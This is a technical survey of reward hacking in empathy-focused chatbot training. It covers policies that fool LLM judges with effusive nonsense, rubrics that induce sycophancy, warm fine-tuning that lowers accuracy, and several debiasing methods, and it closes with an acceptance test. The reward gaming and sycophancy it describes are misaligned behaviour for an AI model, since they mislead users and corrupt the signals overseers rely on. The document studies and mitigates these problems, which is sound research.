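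Echo-N1's second reward came from a judge that decides whether a reply was written by a person or a machine. The researchers first tried prompting existing language models to do this. On their test set, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were right only 42% to 51% of the time.

When the team used a prompted judge as the reward, the judge's score kept rising while the policy wrote effusive nonsense. One reply calls the user "the hero in my heart" and "the light in my eyes", then trails off repeating "you". It is full of affirmation and emotive words that could be addressed to anyone. Gemini classified the reply as human with a confidence of 95 out of 100 and attributed the repetition to overflowing emotion.

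The researchers saved replies like this as a set of hard cases and trained two judges of their own. One took only the reply as input, while the other also took the conversation. To make the second judge use the conversation, they replaced the last reply in some human dialogues with one from a language model. They also swapped the final user messages of two dialogues but kept the replies in place. This swap, called context shuffling, adapts the swapped-message test for empathy classifiers to produce training data.

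The table compares the four judges' test results with how well they worked as rewards. The harder test is the Kimi K2 pairs for the empathy judges and the saved nonsense for the human-likeness judges.

| Judge | Held-out test | Harder test | Result as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, single score (WorldPM) | 98.0% | 78.3% | Replies reached the maximum length |
| Empathy, written reasoning | 93.3% | 69.0% | Steady improvement |
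| Human-likeness, reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% | Natural-sounding but illogical replies |
| Human-likeness, with conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% | The only usable version |

In both cases, the judge that did better in testing worked less well as a reward. The contrast is sharpest for human-likeness, where that judge also did better on the hard cases. Those cases came from a policy that had learned to fool a different judge, so they measured resistance to known tricks. A policy trained on the new judge could still find others. Zhang and colleagues describe its replies as fluent but inconsistent with the conversation, though they publish no measurements from those runs.

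The claims about the finished chatbot, Echo-N1, need more caution. It met the criteria for success in 14 of 30 simulated support conversations, while the Qwen model it was built on met them in none. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored these conversations and had also graded and rewritten the replies used to train the empathy judge, so a bias in Gemini could have affected both the reward and the test. On a test of memory, consistency and common sense, the Qwen model scored 45.5%. The initial fine-tuning lowered the score to 29.1%, and reinforcement learning then recovered about a third of the loss, leaving the finished chatbot at 34.6%.

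NatureSelect also has a commercial interest in the result. The company, also called Natural Selection, specialises in AI companions, and its main product is EVE, a 3D companion app, according to the Chinese games-industry outlet Youxichaguan. The failed runs are more credible than the success because the company had little to gain from reporting them.

### Excessive politeness that no one asked for

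A judge can also cause exaggerated politeness when its scoring criteria don't mention warmth or manners. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next line in everyday conversations written by people. An LLM judge of the same size compared each prediction with the real line, giving up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including the same information.

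The judge's average score rose during training to about 1.4 out of 2, and to about 1.8 when the policy could write out its reasoning first. But when two annotators compared 100 predictions from each model with the real lines, without knowing which was which, the starting model won 36.5% of the comparisons and neither model trained on the judge's scores won any. Both trained models also gave the real lines a lower probability than the starting model had.

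The trained policies wrote long, over-accommodating replies. The version that wrote out its thoughts repeated affirmations and was excessively polite. Other tricks included restating details of the conversation, copying recent lines, asking needless questions and offering several possible replies in brackets. When the researchers added filters and a reward based on length, the policy learned different tricks. The KL penalty was very weak, which probably made these extremes easier to reach.

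Needless questions became more common here, whereas Meta's chatbots asked about half as many when trained on hearts, so an auditor should watch for both increases and decreases. In *PEER*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a newer reward for emotional support and warn that maximising a reward can push replies towards repetitive templates.

The researchers had checked their judge beforehand. On 100 samples, its scores on both criteria correlated at more than 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. On 50 other samples, Claude's scores correlated similarly with human ratings. These checks used replies from before the policy had learned to exploit the judge.

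Gandhi and colleagues found that all the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that a stronger judge is harder to fool. But cost and rate limits kept them from using Claude as the reward, so the policy was never rewarded for finding Claude's own weaknesses. A fair comparison would require training a second policy on Claude's scores.

### Rubrics for empathy and supportiveness

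The wording of an LLM judge's instructions can reward agreement even if their author only wanted kindness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who also analysed preference data, tested this by training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on scores from a judge that followed a rubric for a single value, such as empathy, courtesy or social harmony.

The researchers deliberately chose values likely to encourage sycophancy, to make an effect easier to find. They began with 3,602 values and categories of values from a study of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. A language model estimated how likely each one was to encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight, and the researchers kept the 200 that best combined high risk with frequent use. For each of these, the model predicted which reply a judge devoted to that value would choose in 20 scenarios, each offering a sycophantic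 reply and an appropriate one. For empathy, it predicted the sycophantic reply in 18 of the 20. The researchers then picked 20 values from the 50 with the strongest results, avoiding near-duplicates.

Claude Opus then wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasising it and one emphasising its opposite. None of the rubrics that emphasise a value mentions sycophancy, but several come close to calling for it. The supportiveness rubric rewards replies that "validate their views" and penalises those that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric favours replies that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. The empathy rubric is milder and calls for deep validation of the user's feelings.

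After 1,000 training steps, the researchers tested each model on 3,328 messages designed to invite sycophancy.

| Judge's rubric during training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasises the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasises the opposite | 36.93% |

The headline result of 2.95 percentage points is the difference between the top and bottom rows. Emphasising the value raised inappropriate agreement by only about 2 points compared with a neutral judge. The rest of the gap arises because the opposite rubrics, which often reward correcting the user, lowered inappropriate agreement.

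The emphasising rubric produced more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. The result for empathy was less clear, because even instructing the judge to disregard emotional validation produced slightly more inappropriate agreement than the neutral rubric did. The average gap grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. It was still growing when training ended, so a longer run might have widened it further.

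The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random, and the results were mixed. Emphasising "self-expression" increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising "intellectual objectivity" reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that a rubric can teach a policy to agree inappropriately, but not how often ordinary rubrics do so.

One of the random values was "clinical precision", and the rubric for its opposite told the judge to put warmth and emotional resonance above technical exactness. Emphasising clinical precision led to less inappropriate agreement than emphasising its opposite. This is only one pair of training runs, but because the value wasn't selected for its link to sycophancy, the result suggests that the effect of warm rubrics isn't due only to the adversarial selection.

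### The cost of a warm style

Training a chatbot to write warmly can make it less accurate, even when the training uses no reward. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, then fine-tuned five language models on the rewrites. According to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they instructed GPT-4o to validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and write as if to a trusted friend, while leaving every fact unchanged and adding little length.

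The conversations were an even mix of refusals, factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice and other requests, so the models learned to be warm when answering technical questions as well as when giving personal advice. A reward that ignored the situation might have had much the same effect.

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were.

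| Questions | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| All four tasks, with no personal context | 7.4 |
| User also expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User also expresses admiration for the model or defers to it | 5.2 |
| User also states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| User also states a wrong belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

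The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages. Even so, 7 more errors per 100 questions is a serious loss of accuracy for a change that was supposed to affect only style, and the loss was greater when users were sad.

Several controls make warmth the most likely cause. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so fine-tuning alone does not explain the warm models' extra errors. The warm models' replies were shorter on average (734 characters, against 877), but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and maths hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.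 They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Instructing the original models to be warm had a similar effect, but it was weaker and less consistent.

The warm and cold rewrites may differ in more than warmth. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 rewritten messages against the originals, so some altered facts could have gone unnoticed. They don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this drawback. They suggest that models may have learned from human writing that warmth often goes with avoiding disagreement.

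The study found that training on a warm style reduced accuracy. It used no reward model, so it is not evidence of reward hacking, although people could easily cite it as such. A reward model that favours warm wording might cause the same loss of accuracy by making a policy write in this style, but testing that would require training policies on rewards that differ only in how much they favour warmth.

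### What held-out accuracy can certify

High held-out accuracy shows that a reward model can tell better replies from worse ones when they resemble those in the test set. Low accuracy is a good reason to reject a reward model, since it ranks even ordinary replies poorly. But training moves the policy away from ordinary replies, so high accuracy on the original pairs doesn't guarantee that the reward model will rank the new ones correctly.

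Rare errors are also easy to miss. Suppose a reward model gives a very high score to one unusual kind of reply, which at first makes up one in 1,000 of the policy's replies. A test with 200 pairs contains 400 replies and has a 67% chance of including none of that kind. Each of Meta's training runs scored about 128,000 replies, so about 128 would be of that kind even if training never made it more common.

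An auditor can learn more from the same test pairs by splitting them according to an obvious cue. Measuring accuracy on pairs where the better reply is shorter might have exposed WorldPM's weakness. For warmth, the auditor would measure accuracy on pairs where people preferred the reply with fewer apologies or affirmations. If there are too few of these pairs, the overall accuracy is almost no evidence about misplaced warmth. The auditor can create the missing cases by inserting stock phrases into replies, as in the test of EPITOME's classifier.

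A short trial of reinforcement learning comes closer to actual use. The auditor should have people who can't see the scores compare replies from each saved version of the policy with those of the starting model. If the reward rises while human preference falls, that would be a sign of over-optimisation. In the study of simulated dialogue, just 100 comparisons per model were enough to reveal a fall from 36.5% to zero.

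A trial like this can show that a reward model is safe only for the amount of training it covers. If NatureSelect had stopped its trial at 3,500 samples, WorldPM with a reference answer would have looked safe, even though its replies began to get out of control about 500 samples later.

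## Correcting the reward without removing fitting warmth

Subtracting points for every apology does not properly correct a reward model that overvalues them, because it also penalizes apologies that people want. In the invented scores from the four-cell test, an apology raised the score by 0.9 after a bereavement and by 0.7 after a promotion. If 80% of people want the apology after the bereavement and 95% reject it after the promotion, the gains should be about 1.4 and −2.9. A uniform penalty lowers both gains by the same amount, so it can't raise the first while lowering the second.

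| Penalty per apology | Gain after bereavement | Gain after promotion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 3.6 | −2.7 | −2.9 |

A penalty of 0.7 makes the reward model indifferent to the misplaced apology but removes most of the credit for the fitting one. A penalty of 3.6 scores the promotion case correctly, but it also gives the reply without an apology a 94% chance of being preferred for the bereaved user. The difference between the reward gains from the two apologies should be 4.3, but it stays at 0.2 whatever the penalty. A correction therefore has to make the effect of an apology depend on the user's message.

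Developers can change the training data, edit the finished reward model or score replies by different criteria.

| Correction | What it changes | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding pairs | The reward model sees more pairs in which the marker loses | Rewriting replies and fine-tuning | It learns a uniform penalty |
| Reweighting pairs | Some existing pairs count for more or less | Heavy computation, then retraining | Pairs in which the style was deserved lose weight |
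| Removing a direction | The score ignores part of the internal state | Contrasting examples, no retraining | Useful information disappears too |
| Resetting neurons | Activations linked to a marker stay fixed | A small validation set | The effect may be tiny |
| Editing the final layer | The score depends less on chosen features | Training a small extra network | One edit covers many situations |
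| New criteria for empathy | An LLM judge scores understanding as well as tone | Judging every reply during training | The judge may like the same markers |

### Adding pairs in which the marker loses

Counterfactual data augmentation adds edited examples to the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues searched the Skywork preference data for pairs in which neither reply had the feature they wanted to discourage. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected reply and kept the original chosen reply as the preferred one. They then fine-tuned the reward models on a mix of these new pairs and ordinary Chatbot Arena examples.

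Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, hardly changed. Miscalibration fell for only three of the five features, by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

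The models had not favoured agreeable replies more than people did, so the new pairs made them favour such replies too little. The rise for sycophancy could be partly noise, given how divided the human judges were. Even so, a developer should establish that a reward model overvalues a marker before training it to value the marker less.

This recipe puts the feature in the losing reply of every new pair, whatever the user said, so a reward model can fit the new pairs by penalizing the feature everywhere. For apologies, a developer could instead pair the same reply with and without an apology, labeling the version with the apology as better when the user reports a bereavement and worse when the user reports a promotion. If the new pairs were split evenly between the two cases, a reward model that ignored the user's message would get only half of them right.

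The messages would have to differ in more than mood, as in the swapped-message test, or the model might learn only that an apology is acceptable after sad words. The new pairs should also include longer conversations, because an earlier turn can determine whether an apology fits. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only single questions in English.

### Reweighting the pairs a developer already has

A developer can also keep the existing pairs and change how much weight each one gets. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, calculated these weights from each pair's measured influence on the benchmark RM-Bench. For each prompt, RM-Bench has a correct and a wrong reply, each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct reply has the richer style in Easy comparisons and the plainer style in Hard ones, so a reward model that relies on style does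 well on Easy and badly on Hard.

The method has four steps.

1. **Train a reward model as usual.** The researchers trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 Skywork pairs.
2. **Measure each pair's influence.** They sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model and recorded its loss on every training pair and on each part of RM-Bench. If versions that do better on a given pair also tend to do better on Hard, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy.
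3. **Choose a target and solve for the weights.** The target was a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Hard.
4. **Retrain with the new weights.** If a pair's weight came out negative, the researchers swapped its labels.

In symbols, the influence of pair j on a benchmark loss φ is

influence = −Cov(φ, ℓⱼ − L),

where ℓⱼ is the loss on pair j, L is the average loss over all the pairs, and the covariance runs over the altered versions.

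Accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. The model therefore relied less on style but did not get better overall at recognising correct replies. The target and the main test both came from RM-Bench, which makes the result less surprising.

Measuring the influences took about 2,000 hours of computation on Nvidia's B200 chips, and every new target requires retraining. The weights can be reused within a model family. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 on a larger one, but only 2.8 on a Llama model.

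A side effect of the method shows how correcting the reward could also remove fitting warmth. One part of RM-Bench contains requests that a chatbot should answer rather than refuse. On its Easy comparisons, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the loss to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected reply was a refusal and the chosen reply was at least twice as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and had swapped the labels of 27% of them. When they reset these weights to 1, the loss shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard comparisons remained.

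The long replies in those pairs deserved to win because they answered the question. A correction that targets all apologies could do the same damage to pairs in which a bereaved user received a fitting apology.

The researchers then set a finer target, with separate measures for five kinds of request. This gave better protection to the requests that deserve an answer, and Easy accuracy on them fell by only 1.7 points. However, the gain on Hard shrank to 10.2 points, and the loss on RewardBench 2 grew to 4.3.

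A developer could build a similar target for warmth from pairs where an apology fits and pairs where it doesn't. But reweighting can't supply missing pairs, such as those with misplaced condolences, so the developer may need to add some first.

### Removing a direction from the internal state

Retraining is unnecessary if a developer can find the part of a reward model's internal state that represents the marker. Fein and colleagues did this with a simple piece of linear algebra. Let h be the hidden state at the end of a reply. The final layer converts it into a score:

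r = w·h + b,

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant.

To find the direction for hedging, the researchers collected the hidden states for the hedged answers in their hedging test and for the same answers stated plainly. They subtracted the average state for the plain answers from the average for the hedged ones and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction p. The amount of p in a state is p·h, so removing it gives

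h′ = h − (p·h)p.

The new score is therefore

r′ = r − (w·p)(p·h).

Suppose p is a direction for apologies, w·p is 0.35, and adding an apology increases p·h by 2 after either message. Removing p then reduces the gain by 0.7 in both situations, just as the uniform penalty does. The correction depends on context only if an apology increases p·h by different amounts after the two messages.

Removing a direction can still uncover a sensible preference that a general bias had hidden. After the edit, all five models scored the direct answer higher on questions they had ranked correctly and the hedged answer higher on questions they had ranked wrongly. They apparently encoded information about their own uncertainty, but the general bias against hedging had outweighed it. The same might happen with apologies in a reward model that already distinguishes good news from bad, but with a context effect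 of 0.2, there is little preference to uncover.

Length, hedging and an answer's position in a list were the easier biases to correct, although the position edit clearly helped only three of the five models. When the researchers picked the best of 64 replies, removing the length direction reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.10 to 0.04. Removing all three kinds of direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

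With this treatment, the researchers could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to remove misplaced affirmation, because "you're right" is a good reply to a user who is right. The researchers also classed reward models' preferences for the styles of particular language models as resistant to the treatment.

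Removing too much also destroys useful information. In another test, the researchers added statements of low, medium or high confidence to answers and checked whether each reward model preferred higher confidence on questions it could answer correctly. Full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Half removal left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35. Developers should therefore try several removal strengths and check fitting uses of the marker at each one.

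### Resetting neurons and editing the final layer

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* describes CIRM, a method that adjusts individual neurons in a reward model. The researchers identified neurons whose activations rise or fall with five features of a reply: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the user's words, exclamation marks and bold text. When the reward model scores a reply, CIRM replaces the activations of those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, with their median values.

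CIRM had little effect on accuracy in RewardBench pairs where the better reply had fewer exclamation marks. The reward model GRM stayed at 85.6%, and FsfairX rose from 71.1% to 72.2%, equivalent to one more correct pair out of 97. FsfairX was also among the reward models that scored replies lower when they contained exclamation marks, so it had no obvious excess reward for CIRM to remove.

The same paper compares CIRM with a uniform length penalty of 0.001 points per character. On RM-Bench, the penalty raised FsfairX's accuracy on Hard from 49.8% to 59.6% and lowered it on Easy from 88.4% to 82.4%. CIRM changed both by less than a percentage point. The penalty also gave higher overall accuracy than CIRM, so avoiding a trade-off has little value if the bias remains.

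However, penalizing one feature can increase another. The researchers used the reward models to choose the best and worst of five replies to each prompt, then trained Gemma 2 on those pairs. The trained model averaged 0.50 exclamation marks per answer with GRM, 0.66 with GRM plus the length penalty, and 0.49 with CIRM. The penalty had no such effect with FsfairX. A developer who corrects one marker should still measure the others.

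Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the weights of the final layer, w. They first train a small network to recognise attributes such as length, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use in the hidden state. For each attribute they find a direction C along which the hidden state varies with it, and change the weights to

w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C.

With λ = 1, movement along C adds nothing to the reward under the new weights. For each attribute, the researchers choose the λ that gives the strongest edit without reducing accuracy on ordinary pairs by more than a set amount.

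For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. The ranking doesn't require human preference labels. In 89% of trials, using 100 replies from each part of a dataset led to the same choice of attributes as using all the replies.

Liu and colleagues raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three tests of bias by combining several edits to the models. Fine-tuning the models on edited pairs, a method close to counterfactual augmentation, raised it by only 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 points. The 18-point gain, from 32.8% to only 50.8%, came on pairs in which people had preferred the reply with the less favoured style.

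The researchers also trained policies, which makes this stronger evidence than a benchmark score alone. The table shows Claude Sonnet 5's ratings of two small policies before training and after training on one reward model, with and without the edits.

| Policy | Measure | Before training | Original reward | Edited reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Quality (1–10) | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.53 |
| Qwen3-4B | Unnecessary wordiness | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
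| Qwen3-4B | Sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Quality (1–10) | 3.85 | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Unnecessary wordiness | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The edited reward reduced sycophancy without lowering quality. But a low sycophancy score does not measure whether the policies still agreed with users who were right, and Fein and colleagues had difficulty with this.

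BiasReducer adapts to a dataset but applies the same edit to every message in it. A developer could instead divide conversations into bad news, good news and technical questions, and choose edits for each group. The scores would remain usable because training compares replies to the same message, and those replies would all receive the same edit. This approach would require a program that sorts the messages correctly.

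### Rewarding understanding as well as tone

Instead of repairing a reward model, a developer can ask an LLM judge to score different things. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, based their reward on a psychological theory in which empathy involves both the person offering support and the person seeking it. The policy first writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. GPT-4o-mini gives three scores between 0 and 1:

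- **Resonation:** does the analysis identify the user's feelings, their causes and what the user needs?
- **Expression:** does the reply respond to those feelings without sounding like a template?
- **Reception:** would the user feel understood and supported?

The empathy reward is the harmonic mean of the three,

E = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception).

A fourth score takes the view of a bystander, who marks replies down for wordiness, repetition and flattery. The total is

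reward = E + 0.5 × (bystander score − 1).

The harmonic mean makes it hard for a warm tone to make up for a misunderstanding. A reply that scores 1 for expression but 0.25 each for resonation and reception has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of about 0.33. Meta's proposal to reward hearts only when helpfulness is high follows the same principle. However, the judge scores resonation on the analysis, so a policy could describe a promotion correctly there and then send a stock reply, which only the other scores would penalise.

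On EQ-Bench3, an emotional-intelligence benchmark scored by an LLM judge, training with PERM raised the overall score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 60.1 to 66.6. Partner, an earlier reward from Ashish Sharma's group, scores only the reply. Training with it raised warmth from 10.4 to 11.2 out of 20 but did not improve the overall score, which was 59.7.

Removing the bystander from PERM had a similar effect. Warmth rose from 12.7 to 13.1, while pragmatic emotional intelligence, the practical side of handling a situation, fell from 13.4 to 12.5. This is the closest PERM's evaluation comes to testing for marker exploitation. It suggests that the bystander limits warmth that doesn't help the user, but the benchmark doesn't distinguish fitting phrases from misplaced ones.

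In one study, 68 participants preferred PERM's replies to those of a policy trained on a general Skywork reward model in 72% of comparisons on EQ-Bench3 scenarios. On simpler dialogues, they chose PERM's reply as the more empathetic one exactly half the time.

Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, go further towards a reward that depends on context. Their method, CARE, has a language model write new criteria for each turn of a conversation. It also assigns weights to cognitive empathy (understanding the situation), affective empathy (acknowledging feelings) and proactive empathy (helping the user move forward). An LLM judge scores each reply on the criteria, and

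reward = Σ weight × average score on that dimension's criteria.

The researchers trained the criteria writer on about 1,500 examples and 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. It received a higher reward when its criteria favoured the reply people preferred.

The weights can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example. A sympathetic reply scores 0.2 for cognitive, 0.8 for affective and 0.2 for proactive empathy, while a practical reply scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7 on the same measures.

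| Turn | Weights (cognitive, affective, proactive) | Sympathetic reply | Practical reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| User has just shared bad news | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| User asks what to do next | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

A uniform penalty cannot make this kind of change. But CARE works only if the judge's scores are sound. If the judge gives a stock apology full marks for acknowledging feelings, CARE will still reward the apology whenever that dimension has a high weight.

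CARE's headline results are benchmark scores, and much of the apparent improvement depends on which model is the judge. On EMPA, which tests empathy towards users with different personas, the better version of CARE scored 83.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, compared with 28.1 for the strongest earlier method. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the scores were 38.4 and 25.4. Huang and colleagues also retested PERM. It beat the untrained Qwen model on EQ-Bench3 under all three judges, but did worse than that model on EMPA under two of them.

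The gains could come from better understanding, from wording that LLM judges like, or from both. An auditor could tell these apart by running the four-cell test on the PERM and CARE judges. Echo-N1's safeguards, such as yes/no rewards, could limit how far a policy exploits any remaining error.

### When the better replies contain the marker

A marker can spread even if the reward model does not reward it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed this with an artificial example in *Alignment Tampering*. They fine-tuned a language model so that its good replies tended to mention "AI" and its poor ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the replies for helpfulness and harmlessness.

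When two replies had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in 41.2% of the resulting preference pairs, only the chosen reply contained the word, while in 0.1% only the rejected reply did. A reward model trained on these pairs scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of matched comparisons. After reinforcement learning, nearly every reply contained the word.

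The researchers then replaced this reward model with four that others had trained. All four scored the version without "AI" higher when the content was similar, so they would have passed a paired test. Yet when the researchers used them to select the best of several replies from the same policy, "AI" became more common as the number of candidates grew. The reward models gave higher scores to better replies, which happened to contain the word. When the researchers removed the difference in quality, the increase disappeared.

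The same could happen with apologies. Suppose half of a policy's replies contain an apology, and those replies score 0.2 higher because they are slightly better in other ways. With β = 0.1, reinforcement learning raises their share from 50% to about 88%, even though the reward model gives no credit for the apology itself.

Reward models designed to resist such biases didn't solve the problem. With WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, the word again spread to every reply, though the trained policy beat the original in over 90% of comparisons. With InfoRM, the word appeared in at most 59% of replies, but the win rate reached only 64%. With RRM, the Google DeepMind method, the word appeared in at most 67% of replies, and the win rate reached only 70%. Collecting new preferences from the improved policy and retraining the reward model also reduced the bias by the fifth round,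 but quality again improved less.

Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such strong links between a marker and quality arise naturally. But in their experiments, choosing the best of 16 replies raised the word's frequency from 11% to 33% even when replies with the word were only slightly better. A developer who finds a similar link for apologies could delete the misplaced ones from the policy's best replies and fine-tune the policy on the edited versions. The reward model would then have good replies without apologies to choose from.

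### An acceptance test

A corrected reward has to pass two kinds of test, one on fixed replies and one on a policy trained with it. Both must include situations where the marker fits and situations where it doesn't.

| Marker | Should keep its credit | Should lose its credit |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | The user's father has died | The user has been promoted |
| Affirmation | The user is right but ashamed | The user is wrong about a drug dose |
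| Long expression of sympathy | The user wants to talk about a loss | The user wants to appeal a parking fine |
| Hedge | The user asks about an uncertain prognosis | The user asks for the boiling point of water |
| Question at the end | The user has left something important unclear | The user has asked for a yes or no |

Before training a policy, the auditor should run four checks on both the original and the corrected reward.

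1. **Repeat the four-cell test for each marker.** The messages and phrases should be new, since a reward model may have learned only the examples in the correction. The earlier example suggests using about 400 messages in each situation.
2. **Compare skew and miscalibration with human choices in each situation.** The human judges must see the user's message. Averaging over situations could hide a loss of fitting apologies behind a larger fall in misplaced ones.
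3. **Measure the markers that the correction did not target.** Length, flattery, exclamation marks and confident wording are good candidates, because a penalty on one feature can shift credit to another.
4. **Check general accuracy by type of request.** In the reweighting experiment, overall accuracy fell by less than half a point, while accuracy on requests that deserve an answer fell by about 16 points.

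If the corrected reward passes, the auditor should train two policies from the same starting model with identical settings, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, for at least as long as the planned run. The auditor then counts the markers separately for each situation and has people compare the two policies' replies without telling them which policy wrote which. About 600 replies from each policy would usually be enough to detect a fall in misplaced apologies from 5% to 2%.

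A hypothetical example shows why the counts have to stay separate. An auditor is choosing between two corrections, using a test set with equal numbers of bereavements and promotions.

| Policy's reward | Apologies after bereavement | Apologies after promotion | Apologies overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Correction A | 40% | 2% | 21% |
| Correction B | 88% | 4% | 46% |

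Correction B removed most of the misplaced apologies and kept nearly all the others. Correction A looks far better on the overall count, but it removed more than half of the apologies that bereaved users should have received. The auditor should accept B, provided that people find the resulting replies to bereaved users at least as good as before.
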